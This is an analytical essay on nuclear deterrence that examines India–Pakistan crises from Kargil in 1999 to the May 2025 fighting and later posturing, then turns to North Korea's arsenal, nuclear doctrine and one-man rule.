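The hypothesis rests on very few cases, and some of them look weaker if we include the years before the bomb. China fought India two years before its first test and the Soviet Union less than five years after it. India went to war with Pakistan in 1971, tested a device in 1974, and fought no war in the following five years. North Korea fought a deadly naval battle with South Korea in 2002, four years before its first test, and shelled a South Korean island in 2010, four years after. These states were already prone to conflict, and the bomb made no obvious difference. India and Pakistan fit the hypothesis better, since they fought at Kargil a year after their 1998 tests. But War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* offers other explanations, including the appointment in October 1998 of an army chief, Pervez Musharraf, who had wanted such an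 operation for years.

An observer can also mistake good luck for learning. Suppose we think a pair of nuclear rivals is equally likely to be reckless, with a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war each year, or careful, with a 0.1 per cent chance. Our estimate of the yearly risk is then about 2.6 per cent. After 20 years without nuclear war, we should think the pair is more likely to be careful, and our estimate should fall to about 1.4 per cent, even though neither government has changed its behaviour. We would see the same fall if the rivals had learned caution, so we cannot tell from the absence of nuclear war which explanation is right. Horowitz's evidence is better in this respect because it concerns disputes that did happen.

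Experience can also make governments bolder. Some American officials concluded from the Cuban crisis that firm, gradual pressure would make an opponent back down, and historians have linked that confidence to the escalation in Vietnam. Soviet officials concluded that they must never again be so far behind, and built up their arsenal. Israel treated its strike on Osirak as a success, bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007 and attacked Iran in 2025. A leader who takes a nuclear risk and avoids disaster may credit his own judgment, even if he was lucky.

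Caution that comes from having been frightened may also leave office with the leaders who felt it. In an article summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, Cohen suggests that Musharraf, by then Pakistan's president, may have become more moderate after the long crisis of 2002, but his successors did not have that experience as the country's leader. Treaties, communications links and military procedures can preserve some of what earlier leaders learned, but governments can also abandon them, as the end of New START showed. Nobody who governs a nuclear-armed state today was in power in October 1962. Russia had possessed the bomb for more than 70 years when Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine in 2022 and threatened that any country that interfered would face consequences it had never seen.

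## What have the crises between India and Pakistan shown?

India and Pakistan are a hard test for optimists about nuclear restraint, because they share a border, quarrel over territory and had fought three wars before either had the bomb. The wars of 1947–48 and 1965 were over Kashmir, a Himalayan region that both countries claim in full. A military boundary called the Line of Control divides it between them. Five of the six serious crises between the two countries since their nuclear tests of May 1998 began with an attack by militants whom India linked to Pakistan.

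The political scientists Sumit Ganguly and S. Paul Kapur disagreed about this record in their book *India, Pakistan, and the Bomb* (2010). Ganguly argued that fear of nuclear war had kept each crisis from growing into a full-scale war. Kapur argued that the bomb had helped to cause the crises. Pakistan wants to change who controls Kashmir but has the weaker army, so a challenge used to risk a crushing Indian reply. Once Pakistan had the bomb, Indian leaders had to worry that such a reply could lead to nuclear war. A crisis between nuclear-armed states also leads foreign governments to mediate quickly, which Pakistan wants and India does not. On this account, as in Powell's model, the danger of nuclear war lets Pakistan start small fights.

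### Kargil, the standoff and Mumbai

In the winter of 1998–99, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control near Kargil and occupied mountain posts that Indian troops had left because of the cold. India discovered them in May and spent more than two months driving them out with infantry, artillery and aircraft. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee forbade the air force to cross the line, although bombing the supply routes behind it would have made this easier. India counted 527 of its soldiers dead, and estimates of Pakistan's dead range from about 400 to several thousand.

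On 31 May 1999 Pakistan's foreign secretary, Shamshad Ahmad, warned that his country would not hesitate to use any weapon in its arsenal to defend its territory. Bruce Riedel, an adviser to President Clinton, later wrote that American intelligence had seen signs that Pakistan was preparing nuclear missiles. When Clinton raised this with Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif in Washington on 4 July, Sharif seemed not to know about it. Pervez Musharraf, the army chief who had planned the operation, denied the story and wrote in his memoirs that Pakistan's nuclear capability was not yet operational. Sharif agreed at the meeting to pull the troops back, and the fighting ended later that month.

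The crisis of 2001–02 began on 13 December 2001, when five gunmen attacked India's parliament and killed nine people. India blamed two groups based in Pakistan, Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Muhammad, and sent about half a million soldiers towards the border, who took around three weeks to get into position. By then American officials were pressing India to wait, and in January Musharraf, who had seized power in 1999, promised to stop militants from operating on Pakistani soil. In May 2002 gunmen killed more than 30 people at an army camp in Jammu, many of them soldiers' wives and children, and war looked close again.

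Pakistan tested three missiles in the last week of May 2002. Musharraf later said he had sent Vajpayee a warning not to expect a conventional war if Indian troops crossed the border, though his spokesman denied that he had meant nuclear weapons. The American diplomat Richard Armitage got Musharraf to promise to end infiltration into Kashmir, and India began withdrawing its army in October without having launched a strike into Pakistan. Several hundred Indian soldiers still died during the mobilization, many in accidents or while laying mines.

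In November 2008 ten gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba sailed from Karachi to Mumbai and killed 166 people over three days. India again did not strike. Its foreign secretary, Shivshankar Menon, wrote in his book *Choices* that he had first wanted a visible military reply. He came to think that bombing would unite Pakistanis behind their army and turn a clear case of terrorism into one more quarrel between the two countries. These reasons are mainly political, which is evidence against crediting the bomb with every instance of Indian restraint.

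India and Pakistan did hardly any nuclear signalling in 2008. Four days before the Mumbai attack, Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, had said that Pakistan would not use nuclear weapons first, which was not the army's policy. But during the crisis a hoaxer posing as India's foreign minister telephoned Zardari and threatened war, and Pakistan put its air force on high alert. Tension eased over the following months, after Pakistan arrested several suspects and acknowledged that the attackers had planned part of the operation on its soil.

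### Plans for a short war

The slow mobilisation of 2001–02 embarrassed India's generals because it gave foreign governments three weeks to intervene. In 2004 the army outlined a plan, soon known as **Cold Start**, to attack within days using several division-sized forces. These forces would seize shallow strips of Pakistani land, large enough to bargain with but too small to justify a nuclear reply. No Indian government publicly endorsed the plan, and an army chief acknowledged it only in 2017.

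To judge how much land was "too small", Indian planners could refer to what was said by Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai, who from December 1998 ran the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. *Pakistan steps up strategic rhetoric*, a commentary in The Tribune by a former chairman of India's National Security Advisory Board, reports Kidwai as saying that Pakistan would consider using nuclear weapons if India occupied a large part of the country, destroyed most of its armed forces, strangled its economy or stirred up widespread internal subversion.

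A quick, shallow invasion would cross none of the four thresholds, so Pakistan wanted a nuclear threat that would deter one. In 2011 it introduced Nasr, a missile with a range of 60 kilometres that could carry a small nuclear warhead to advancing Indian troops. From 2013 Kidwai called the wider policy **full spectrum deterrence**. In 2015 he said it was meant to leave India no room for war below the nuclear level. The policy also relied on the Shaheen-3, which has a range of 2,750 kilometres and could reach Indian bases in the Andaman and Nicobar Islands, on the far side of the Bay of Bengal.

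India's nuclear doctrine, published in 2003, combines no first use with **massive retaliation**. India promises to answer any nuclear attack on its territory, or on its forces anywhere, with a strike that would do unacceptable damage. It makes an exception to no first use for a major chemical or biological attack. The promise covers Indian tanks inside Pakistan, so the doctrine calls for the same retaliation if Pakistan fires a single Nasr warhead at them as if it destroyed Delhi.

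Neither threat is easy to believe. India would have to destroy Pakistani cities because it had lost some tanks, knowing that Pakistan could then destroy Indian cities. Pakistan would have to explode nuclear weapons on its own land, perhaps near its own towns, and gamble that India would not retaliate as it had threatened. Nasr might not even stop the tanks. If one small warhead disables every tank within 500 metres and the tanks keep 300 metres apart, each warhead stops about nine of them. Stopping 300 would then take about 35 warheads, a fifth of Pakistan's arsenal. Nasr's main effect is to make a border war more likely to get out of control. To have that effect, it would have to be near the front early in the fighting, where Indian troops could overrun it and local commanders would be under pressure to fire.

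### India starts to hit back

India's next two replies did not involve tanks. On 18 September 2016 gunmen killed 19 soldiers at an army base at Uri, close to the Line of Control. Eleven days later India announced that its special forces had crossed the line and attacked militants who were waiting to infiltrate. They apparently went no further than about three kilometres. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, talked that month of using tactical nuclear weapons if his country's safety was at stake. But Pakistan denied that any raid had happened and said only that two of its soldiers had died in cross-border firing. The denial meant it did not have to retaliate, and both governments could tell their voters that they had come out well.

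On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary troops at Pulwama in Kashmir. Twelve days later Indian aircraft attacked what India called a training camp near Balakot, about 50 kilometres beyond the Line of Control, in territory that India does not claim. No nuclear-armed state had previously used air power on another's territory. India said it had killed a very large number of militants, but commercial satellite images showed the buildings still standing.

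Pakistani aircraft dropped bombs near Indian army posts in Kashmir the next day and shot down a MiG-21, whose pilot Pakistan captured. In the confusion India's air defences shot down an Indian helicopter, killing six airmen and a civilian on the ground. Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that decides on the use of nuclear weapons. Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, later wrote that his Indian counterpart had told him Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons for a strike and India was considering doing the same. Pompeo may have exaggerated, and neither government has confirmed the story. Pakistan returned the pilot on 1 March and the crisis ended.

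### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, in a meadow near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. Many survivors said the gunmen had singled out Hindu men. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India released little evidence, but most foreign governments accepted its conclusion because Pakistan had a long history of supporting militant groups. On 23 April India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the rivers that both countries depend on, and Pakistan replied that it would treat any diversion of water as an act of war.

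*Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), by Christopher Clary, is the most detailed public reconstruction of the fighting. Clary published it 18 days after the ceasefire and warned that disinformation from both countries made many details uncertain.

Shortly after midnight on 7 May India struck nine sites that it linked to militant groups, five in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and four in Punjab, the Pakistani heartland. The strikes on the Punjabi towns of Muridke and Bahawalpur were the deepest in the province since the war of 1971. India used cruise missiles against Pakistan for the first time. It avoided military targets and called the operation "non-escalatory". Pakistan reported 40 civilian deaths, while India claimed to have killed more than 100 terrorists. Clary doubts that many terrorists were at the sites, since Pakistan had two weeks' warning and was reportedly emptying likely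 targets.

India may have lost several aircraft because of this restraint. It did not attack Pakistan's air defences because it wanted to avoid hitting the country's armed forces, and Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian jets within hours. The Stimson Center reconstruction found evidence for up to four losses. General Anil Chauhan, then India's most senior military officer, acknowledged unspecified losses at the end of May but rejected the figure of six. In August 2025 India's air chief claimed that India had shot down six Pakistani aircraft, and Pakistan denied losing any.

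Both sides now had something to boast about, and the crisis could have ended. But over the next two nights India reported waves of Pakistani drones, apparently sent to probe its air defences. Pakistan publicly denied launching them. India replied by attacking air defence sites, including a radar at Lahore, and described its response as equal in intensity to Pakistan's. Pakistanis who believed their government saw an unprovoked attack on their second-largest city, and the army's spokesman said that India had "lost the plot". Destroying radars also made a larger air attack easier, so even a Pakistani officer who knew about the drones could not easily tell whether India was making a measured reply or preparing for such an attack.

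American officials grew alarmed before the heaviest fighting began. On 8 May Vice President JD Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". About a day later he telephoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn him of a high probability of dramatic escalation. CNN reported that Vance's change of position followed "alarming intelligence", which nobody has explained. Clary thinks the United States may have seen Pakistan getting ballistic missiles ready to fire, and possibly also a change in the readiness of its nuclear forces.

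Pakistan fired its Fatah missiles at Indian bases on the night of 9–10 May, the first time it had used conventionally armed ballistic missiles against India. That night India hit at least 11 sites, including the Nur Khan air base, where the explosions were close enough to wake people in Islamabad. It cratered runways at some bases and damaged hangars at others. Satellite pictures confirm most of India's claimed strikes on air bases. Pakistan claimed major damage at 15 Indian bases, but India acknowledged only limited damage at four, and no public picture has shown more.

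Nobody outside the two governments can say with confidence who began this last round. India apparently intercepted a Pakistani missile near Sirsa, about 130 kilometres from the border, shortly after midnight. About two hours later, Pakistan's military spokesman announced that India had fired six missiles that landed on its own territory. There is no evidence that this happened. According to the Stimson Center, Pakistan may have been inventing a pretext for its own missile attack, or it may have misread signs of an Indian attack. If Pakistan misread the signs, this was the kind of false warning Sagan feared, and it came during heavy fighting.

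At 7.30 a.m. on 10 May the Pakistani military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority. Three hours later the defence minister said that no meeting was scheduled. Between the two statements, or shortly before them, the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, spoke to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, and appears to have persuaded him to agree to a ceasefire. The announcement of the meeting was the most open nuclear signal of the four days, and it may have been aimed at Washington as much as at Delhi. Clary judged that the two sides had made fewer nuclear signals than in many earlier crises.

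By the Indian account, the head of Pakistan's military operations first called his Indian counterpart at 9.15, but India did not answer. They spoke early in the afternoon and agreed at 3.30 to stop fighting. Two hours later, President Trump announced the ceasefire as the product of American mediation. Fewer than 200 people had died on both sides, many of them villagers and soldiers near the Line of Control, where the armies fired artillery at each other throughout. India has since put the names of six service members killed in its campaign, Operation Sindoor, on the national war memorial, according to The Week's *Indian soldiers killed in action during Operation Sindoor* (2026).

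### What the two governments still dispute

India says that the ceasefire was a bilateral agreement and that Pakistan asked for it after being beaten. Pakistan credits the United States with the ceasefire and says that its own strikes restored deterrence. Chauhan, by then retired, partly reconciled these accounts in Hindustan Times' *Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting* (2026). He thinks Pakistan asked for a ceasefire because it believed its strikes had worked. He said India had more waves of attacks planned and took its time to reply. According to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026), he also said that the air base at Sargodha remained cleared for attack after Pakistan had sought talks, because India was determined to strike last.

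If Chauhan is right about Pakistan's motives, the fighting stopped partly because one side overestimated what it had achieved. This is plausible because, as Clary points out, Munir seems to have accepted the ceasefire before his staff could have assessed the damage properly. In Waltz's theory, nuclear-armed rivals stop fighting because they can foresee the consequences of continuing. In May 2025, India and Pakistan may instead have stopped because each could believe it had won, and accurate information might have prolonged the crisis.

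Chauhan also reopened the question of whether India had hit Kirana Hills, near Sargodha, where Pakistan is rumoured to store nuclear weapons. Two days after the ceasefire Air Marshal A. K. Bharti denied that it had, and Clary found almost no evidence of a hit. But in August 2026 Chauhan said that an Indian loitering munition, a drone that circles in search of a radar and dives on it, "must have come and hit one of those hills". He explained in Hindustan Times' *India didn't target Pakistan's Kirana Hills; loitering munition hit it inadvertently* (2026) that such a drone flies for about two hours and comes down somewhere if it finds no target.

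His "must have" suggests he was inferring this, not citing a record of the strike. If he is right, India hit a suspected nuclear site by accident and denied it, perhaps without knowing it had done so. A small drone warhead could do little damage to weapons stored inside a hill, but a Pakistani officer watching the explosion could not have known that it was a mistake. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. In the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* (2025), Rabia Akhtar counted that agreement among the few safeguards that had held, but it cannot prevent an accidental strike by a stray drone.

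China, a third nuclear-armed state, also took some part. Pakistan used Chinese fighters and missiles, and Eurasia Review's *Behind Pakistan Stands China* (2026) describes an interview on Chinese state television in which an engineer confirmed that Chinese technicians had been in Pakistan to support them. An Indian general has claimed that Pakistani officers knew so much about Indian deployments during the talks that China must have been passing them intelligence, but this remains an Indian suspicion. If India had killed Chinese technicians at an air base, China might have been drawn directly into the crisis.

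### How the limits moved

| Crisis | Furthest Indian strike | Target | Furthest Pakistani action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargil, 1999 | None beyond the Line of Control | Pakistani troops on the Indian side | Troops several kilometres across the line |
| Standoff, 2001–02 | None | None | None |
| Mumbai, 2008 | None | None | None |
| Uri, 2016 | About 3 km past the line, by Indian accounts | Militants waiting to cross | None, since Pakistan denied the raid |
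| Balakot, 2019 | About 50 km past the line, in undisputed Pakistan | Alleged training camp | Bombs near army posts in Indian-administered Kashmir |
| 7 May 2025 | Bahawalpur, about 100 km from the border | Sites linked to militants | Shot down Indian aircraft over India |
| 10 May 2025 | Air bases across Pakistan, one beside the capital | Pakistan's armed forces | Missiles and drones at air bases, one missile about 130 km inside India |

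India did not cross the Line of Control in 1999, but it sent soldiers across in 2016 and aircraft in 2019, and in 2025 it struck targets across Pakistan. The main change on the last night of the 2025 fighting was that India attacked Pakistan's armed forces directly, after mostly avoiding them for three days. Deaths have not risen in the same way. The 1999 Kargil war killed at least five times as many people as the 2025 fighting, in which both sides used missiles, drones and artillery but did not try to take land.

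Ganguly's best evidence comes from comparing the 1999 Kargil conflict with the 1965 war. In both years Pakistan sent men across the line dividing Kashmir. India responded in 1965 by invading Pakistan itself and advancing on Lahore, but in 1999 it fought uphill on its own side of the line. Ganguly attributes this difference mainly to nuclear weapons. Kapur replied that India was winning in 1999 without crossing the line and wanted foreign governments on its side. Indian leaders he interviewed said they would have crossed if the campaign had been failing. They may have overstated their boldness once the danger had passed, so the interviews do not settle the matter, but they weaken the case for treating Kargil as proof of nuclear deterrence.

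The lack of a bigger war since 1990 is only weak evidence that nuclear weapons prevented one. India and Pakistan fought three wars in the 43 years before 1990, when Pakistan probably had its first usable weapons, and one in the 36 years since, if we count Kargil. At the earlier rate, we would expect about two and a half wars in the later period, but the chance of seeing one or none would be more than one in four even if the bomb had made no difference. The two countries also went from 1971 to 1990 without a war, before Pakistan had the bomb.

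Kapur can point out that Pakistan's army attacked at Kargil within a year of the nuclear tests. But Pakistan had sent irregular fighters into Kashmir in 1947 and 1965, when it had no nuclear weapons, and the insurgency it supported there began in 1989. It has not tried to seize land with its own troops since Kargil. If the bomb made Pakistan bolder, the effect on its army seems to have been brief, which would fit the nuclear learning hypothesis. Militants continued their attacks, but it is often unclear how far the Pakistani state directed them, and groups with their own aims can attack a bus or a hotel without the protection of Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

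India's widening strikes only partly fit either scholar's position. Kapur's theory depends on Pakistan's nuclear weapons protecting it from retaliation, and they have protected it less each time. But he correctly predicted that Pakistani challenges would drive India towards more aggressive plans. Ganguly can still say that both governments kept the fighting limited in 2025, even when they surprised each other, but the limit he credits with keeping the wars small has shifted since he wrote. Pakistan's full spectrum deterrence has not prevented conventional attacks either. Its Nasr missile is meant to stop an Indian army from crossing the border, and since 2019 India has used bombs, drones and missiles instead.

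We should be careful about concluding from six crises without nuclear use that the risk is low. If each crisis had carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of getting through all six without it would have been 89 per cent. Even at 10 per cent each, it would have been slightly better than even. The next crisis is also unlikely to resemble the average of the past ones. Modi said after the ceasefire that India would not give in to "nuclear blackmail", so an Indian government that responded to another massacre with less force than in 2025 would look weak at home.

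### Warheads at sea, and the threats of October 2026

India has also been changing the nuclear force behind these limited strikes. Kristensen and Korda think it may now have a dozen warheads at sea, which would be its first such deployment in peacetime, according to ThePrint's *Small spike in India nuclear stockpile* (2026). A submarine that returned to port in a crisis to collect its warheads would give up the secrecy that protects it, so regular patrols make sense only if the weapons are already on board.

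The estimate is an inference from India's equipment and behaviour. The submarine *Arihant* made its first deterrence patrol in 2018, and a former admiral told an Indian news site that it had carried nuclear-tipped missiles. According to India's World, India's defence ministry has not responded to the estimate. If it is right, a few Indian crews now live with complete nuclear weapons for weeks at a time, and India has to rely on its launch codes and crews for safety because those warheads are no longer stored apart from their missiles.

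Pakistan's nuclear advisers also see a danger in India's nuclear posture. At a conference in Islamabad on 20–21 October 2026, Kidwai, now an adviser to the National Command Authority, said that Pakistan could review its own "deployment options" (Pakistan Observer, *Need for strategic balance*, 2026). He argued that India was abandoning its pledge of no first use. Lieutenant General Sarfraz Sattar, another former head of the Strategic Plans Division, also cited India's canister-stored missiles, multiple warheads and missile defences as concerns (Indian Defense News, *Pakistan Signals Nuclear Review As India's Missile And Submarine Capabilities Expand*, 2026). In London the same month, Lieutenant General Mazhar Jamil, also an adviser to the National Command Authority, called the Indian pledge "just a diplomatic ruse" (Arab News, 2026).

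The submarine is poor evidence for this charge. Twelve warheads could not destroy an arsenal of 170, and a hidden force is most useful to a government that expects to be hit first. Sattar's longer list is stronger evidence. Accurate missiles that are always ready to fire could destroy many Pakistani weapons on the ground, and missile defences might then stop some of the rest. Pakistani planners have to consider this whether or not India intends it. Kidwai gave India a similar reason to worry when he boasted in the same speech that there was nowhere for India's strategic weapons "to hide". An Indian admiral could cite that to argue for more submarines. Kidwai wants Pakistan to put its own nuclear weapons at sea in reply.

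He was even blunter about conventional war. Pakistan's policy, which he calls "quid pro quo plus", is to hit back harder than it has been hit. He urged Pakistan to strike at the heart of India's vulnerabilities in the next conflict, with a blow that is "severe and unforgiving". The Tribune's commentator read this as a sign that Pakistan now thinks it can match India without nuclear weapons, helped by Chinese arms and new allies, including its partners in the Makkah Defence Pact. That would be welcome if it made Pakistan rely less on Nasr. But by Chauhan's account India insists on striking last, so a fight in which Pakistan always hits back harder could escalate quickly. If each reply were half as heavy again as the blow before it, the sixth reply would be about 11 times as heavy as the first blow. In 2025 the two sides stopped after four days with American help, and at least one of them may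 have misjudged how well it had done.

Jamil compared escalation in South Asia to an elevator rather than the ladder earlier strategists had imagined. He thinks the fighting in 2025 crossed so many thresholds that the next crisis could begin near the top. He also offered talks, starting with a joint mechanism for managing crises. India says normal talks are impossible while cross-border terrorism continues. A Pakistani federal minister visited Delhi for a cultural forum in November 2026, the first to come in more than three years according to ABP Live (2026). webindia123's *Is Operation Sindoor still ongoing?* (2026) reported that an Indian opposition leader used the visit to ask Modi whether Operation Sindoor was still going on. That month Pakistan extended its ban on Indian aircraft, by then more than a year and a half old, until 24 December.

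## Does deterrence work with North Korea's small arsenal and single ruler?

North Korea strains deterrence in a way that India and Pakistan do not. The United States has about 60 times as many usable warheads, South Korea has much stronger conventional forces, and Kim Jong Un alone decides whether the North uses its nuclear weapons. Waltz would have expected Kim to be careful, since he has a country and a dynasty to lose. A pessimist would reply that Kim could lose his weapons, his communications and his life within hours of a war starting, so he might feel he had to fire before that happened.

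### A small arsenal on trucks

North Korea tested nuclear devices six times between October 2006 and September 2017. The first test yielded less than a kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT), and the last, which the government called a hydrogen bomb, yielded more than 100 kilotons. SIPRI estimates that North Korea has 60 assembled warheads, 30 more than it estimated in 2023 (The Asia Business Daily, *President Lee*, 2026). South Korea's defence minister said in August 2026 that private research organisations put the number at 80 to 120, though he could not officially confirm it (The Korea Times, *North Korea's Kim urges wider tactical nuclear weapons deployment on facility tour*).

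The estimates differ partly because outsiders do not know how much highly enriched uranium North Korea has. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, in the same SIPRI yearbook as Kristensen and Korda, estimates that North Korea had 330 to 1,860 kilograms at the start of 2025. That is enough for 13 to 74 bombs at 25 kilograms each, and a design that used less uranium would allow more. The South Korean defence scholar Yong-sup Han thinks the country can produce material for another 7 to 18 weapons a year (Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*).

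Kristensen and Korda believe that nearly all the warheads are simple fission bombs and only a few are thermonuclear. They know of no public evidence that North Korea has an operational warhead for a missile that could reach the American mainland. Van Diepen (2026) takes the long-range force more seriously in *Is North Korea Pursuing a "Juche-Oriented" Nuclear Triad?* He thinks some of the warheads are almost certainly for the country's ten or more intercontinental missiles, because those missiles have no use except to carry nuclear warheads. By Waltz's reasoning the disagreement hardly matters, because no American president could be sure that Los Angeles was safe.

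Most of these missiles travel on trucks, and Van Diepen considers the launchers highly survivable once they have left their bases. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, and a later US Air Force survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Drones and satellites have since made the search easier. DT Next's *Existential deterrence*, a commentary on the 2026 war with Iran, describes Iranian launchers as vulnerable to air power.

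Suppose a surprise attack has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 60 warheads, independently of the others. On average six survive, and the chance of destroying them all is about 0.2 per cent. Even at 99 per cent for each warhead, the chance of destroying them all is only 55 per cent. Real outcomes would not be independent, since an attacker with a well-placed spy might find every launcher at once, but the risk that some warheads survive should still make Washington hesitate. Kim, however, would expect the same attack to destroy 54 of his 60 warheads.

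### The pressure to fire early

South Korea openly plans to destroy the North's missiles before launch if it detects preparations for an attack, and to strike the leadership in retaliation if that fails. It set up a strategic command for these missions in 2024. So Kim has to expect that a war would begin with an attempt to disarm him and perhaps to kill him.

*Preparing for and countering limited nuclear attacks in East Asia*, an Atlantic Council report (Garlauskas, Park and Imai, 2026), argues that a nuclear-armed state that is losing to the United States is more likely to launch a limited nuclear attack than to accept defeat. The report defines a limited attack as one restricted in its scale, damage or targets. A single small warhead on an air base would be an example. The attacker would hope to shock the other side into stopping, while keeping enough weapons to threaten something worse.

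A ruler who wants to survive could decide to fire a nuclear weapon if he is losing a war. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Kim thinks he is 80 per cent likely to lose power if he keeps fighting without nuclear weapons and 60 per cent likely to lose it if he fires one. Firing then looks like the better choice, though still a terrible one. In peacetime, when his chance of losing power to a foreign attack might be 1 per cent, firing would be irrational. A threat of retaliation restrains him only while it makes firing look worse than holding back, and holding back looks worse as a war turns against him.

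North Korea's law of September 2022 on its nuclear forces reflects these fears. It puts the weapons under Kim's "monolithic command", but if an attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan drawn up beforehand. Garlauskas and colleagues read this as orders that Kim has given in advance. The law also permits nuclear use in five other situations:

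- an actual or imminent attack with weapons of mass destruction;
- an actual or imminent attack on the leadership or the nuclear command;
- a fatal military attack on strategic targets;
- a need to stop a war from spreading or dragging on, or to seize the initiative in it;
- a threat to the existence of the state or its people.

The fourth condition could cover almost any war that North Korea was not winning quickly.

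A reasonable argument for the automatic strike is that Kim has less reason to fire in a hurry if his death would not stop the retaliation. Britain's letters of last resort serve a similar purpose. But British submarines are hard to find and their crews have time to check what has happened, while North Korean officers would be under bombardment. American and South Korean aircraft would probably attack radars and communications early in any war, and an officer cut off from Pyongyang might wrongly conclude that Kim was dead. Saddam Hussein's orders created the same danger in 1991. Many North Korean missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so the allies could also hit nuclear weapons without meaning to.

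North Korea wrote its nuclear status into its constitution in 2023. The revisions that Han examined in July 2026 go further, calling the country a "responsible nuclear weapons state" and setting out rules of nuclear command. He takes them as a sign that it has ruled out giving up the weapons. On a tour of weapons plants in November 2026, Kim called for tactical nuclear weapons "across multiple domains for different missions" and said he would regard any attempt to deny the country's nuclear status as a declaration of war. Shin Jong-woo, a South Korean analyst quoted in the Korea Times, thinks the phrase could mean targets beyond the peninsula, including the American mainland.

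Han also cites drills in which North Korean forces simulate nuclear strikes on air bases, ports and command posts in the South. He concludes that a force once meant to protect the regime is now meant for coercion and fighting a war. That may be right, but a frightened ruler who expected to lose a conventional war would practise the same strikes. The new weapons weaken Kim's personal control, whatever he wants them for. North Korea began putting nuclear cruise missiles on ships in 2023 and gave its air force a nuclear role in November 2025. More units will have to handle warheads, and in a war they would do so close to the front.

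### What one-man rule changes

In August 2017 President Trump's national security adviser, H. R. McMaster, publicly doubted that classical deterrence theory applied to a government like North Korea's. Some evidence supports his worry. The political scientist Jessica Weeks has found that the leaders of **personalist regimes**, governments in which one ruler decides with few institutional checks, start more international conflicts than autocrats who answer to a party. She also found that they lose a larger share of their wars and are less likely than other leaders to lose office after a defeat.

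One problem with deterring a single ruler is that his subordinates may hide bad news from him. American researchers who interviewed Saddam Hussein's captured generals after 2003 found that they had often hidden the army's poor state from him because reporting bad news was dangerous. Kim Jong Un had his own uncle executed in 2013, so a North Korean officer who learned that the missile crews could not hide properly, or that a warhead might not work, would have good reason to keep quiet. Kim could then overrate his forces and take a risk he would otherwise have refused.

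Kim Jong Un can order a nuclear strike alone, and nobody around him can easily say no. An American president can also order one alone, but General John Hyten, then in charge of the US arsenal, said in November 2017 that he would tell the president if an order was illegal. Soviet leaders removed Khrushchev in 1964, and his gamble in Cuba was one of their complaints. North Korea has no body that could remove Kim short of a coup.

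These are reasons to expect misjudgment, not indifference to death. Kim would lose more from a nuclear war than almost anyone. Since November 2022 he has shown his daughter in public, and South Korea's intelligence service believes he is preparing her to succeed him. If so, he wants the state to outlast him. One ruler can also be simpler to deter than a committee, because a threat to his life threatens the only person who decides. But the same threat gives him a reason to fire if he believes an attack on him has begun.

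### No second Korean war

North Korea attacked South Korean and American targets many times before it had nuclear weapons, and two of its attacks since 2006 were serious enough to risk a war:

| Date | Attack | Deaths on the other side | Military reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1968 | Commandos tried to kill the South Korean president | About 30 | None against the North's territory |
| April 1969 | Fighters shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft | 31 | None |
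| October 1983 | Agents bombed a South Korean delegation in Rangoon | 21 | None |
| November 1987 | Agents blew up a South Korean airliner | 115 | None |
| June 2002 | Patrol boat fired on a South Korean vessel | 6 | Fire at sea |
| *October 2006* | *First nuclear test* | | |
| March 2010 | Torpedo sank the warship *Cheonan* | 46 | None |
| November 2010 | Artillery shelled Yeonpyeong island | 4 | About 80 shells at North Korean positions |

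An investigation led by South Korea concluded that a North Korean submarine had sunk the *Cheonan*, a South Korean warship, which North Korea denies. South Korea cut off most trade but did not retaliate by force. Eight months after the sinking, the North fired about 170 shells at Yeonpyeong, killing two marines and two civilians. Robert Gates, then the American defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that South Korea's first plans for retaliation, which involved aircraft as well as artillery, seemed disproportionate. He wrote that he and other senior officials spent days on the telephone urging restraint.

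Kim's father, Kim Jong Il, and grandfather, Kim Il Sung, carried out worse attacks before North Korea had the bomb, and nobody invaded. This weakens the pessimists' argument that the bomb gave Kim Jong Il the confidence to kill 50 people in 2010. The only attack in the table that drew fire onto North Korean soil came after the North had tested nuclear weapons. North Korea has made no comparable attack since 2010, although its arsenal is now many times larger.

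The crisis of 2017 was more directly about nuclear weapons. North Korea tested its first intercontinental missiles in July. On 8 August Trump threatened it with "fire and fury", and the North replied with a plan to fire four missiles into the sea near the American island of Guam. A week later Kim said he would watch American behaviour a little longer, and he never carried out the plan. He did fire missiles over Japan, and he tested his largest bomb on 3 September. In late November he tested a missile that seemed able to reach the whole United States and declared his nuclear force complete. By January North Korea was talking to South Korea about the Winter Olympics, and Kim met Trump in June 2018.

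Trump and Kim both stepped back, as optimists about deterrence would have predicted. But Kim had by then finished the tests he wanted and had reason to seek relief from sanctions, so we can't be sure that fear of war changed his mind. The timing of a false alarm was also lucky. On 13 January 2018 an emergency worker in Hawaii mistook a drill for a real attack and sent out a ballistic missile warning. The correction came 38 minutes later. The mistake did no harm in a month when tension was falling, but it might have been more dangerous in September 2017.

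### The guns facing Seoul

North Korea could devastate South Korea long before it had a nuclear weapon. Seoul lies about 40 kilometres from the border. RAND researchers estimated in 2020 that nearly 6,000 North Korean guns and rocket launchers were within range of large South Korean population centres, and that in the worst case they could kill or injure more than 200,000 people in an hour.

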